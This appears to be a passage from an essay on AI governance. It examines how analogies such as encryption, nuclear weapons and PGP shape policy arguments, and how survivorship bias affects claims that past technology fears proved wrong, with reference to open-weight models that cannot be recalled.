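Advocates tend to pick the case that suits them. Supporters of open weights cite encryption, where controls failed. Supporters of international control cite nuclear weapons, which far fewer countries acquired than American officials had feared in the 1960s. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a pollutant, and describes how lawyers fight "battles of analogies" in court. In a copyright dispute, artists called image generators collage tools, while others compared them to an inspector who measures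 paintings.

The choice of comparison can affect policy. LawAI cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Most of the "virus" group still favoured policing, so the comparison changed only some minds. A reasonable precaution is to name the feature a comparison depends on. For example, the history of PGP is relevant to GLM-5.3 because people can copy both. It would still be relevant if PGP's defenders had been wrong about everything else.

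The other bias comes from which technologies people remember. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun have argued that past fears of fire, printing or trains turned out to be wrong. *AI risk and survivorship bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that such lists include only technologies that proved safe. They omit passenger airships and certain pesticides, where the warnings were right.

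A commenter replied that engines also caught fire many times before engineers learned to prevent it, and that people could make AI safe in the same way. The essay's author answered that this assumes AI is a technology people can make safe by trial and error, which is the point in dispute. The commenter's argument is strong for a chatbot that leaks conversation titles but weaker for an open-weight model, because a developer who improves the next version still can't recall the one already released.

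The nine cases here have the same weakness, because they include only damage that people could recover from. Networks recovered from Slammer within days, and no encryption failure destroyed the web, so the older gaps show how people repaired survivable damage but not how likely worse damage is. The selection can also make early releases look more harmful than they are, because each case became known through harm or alarm. Few people document an insecure product that nobody attacked, so the table can't show how often an early release does no harm.
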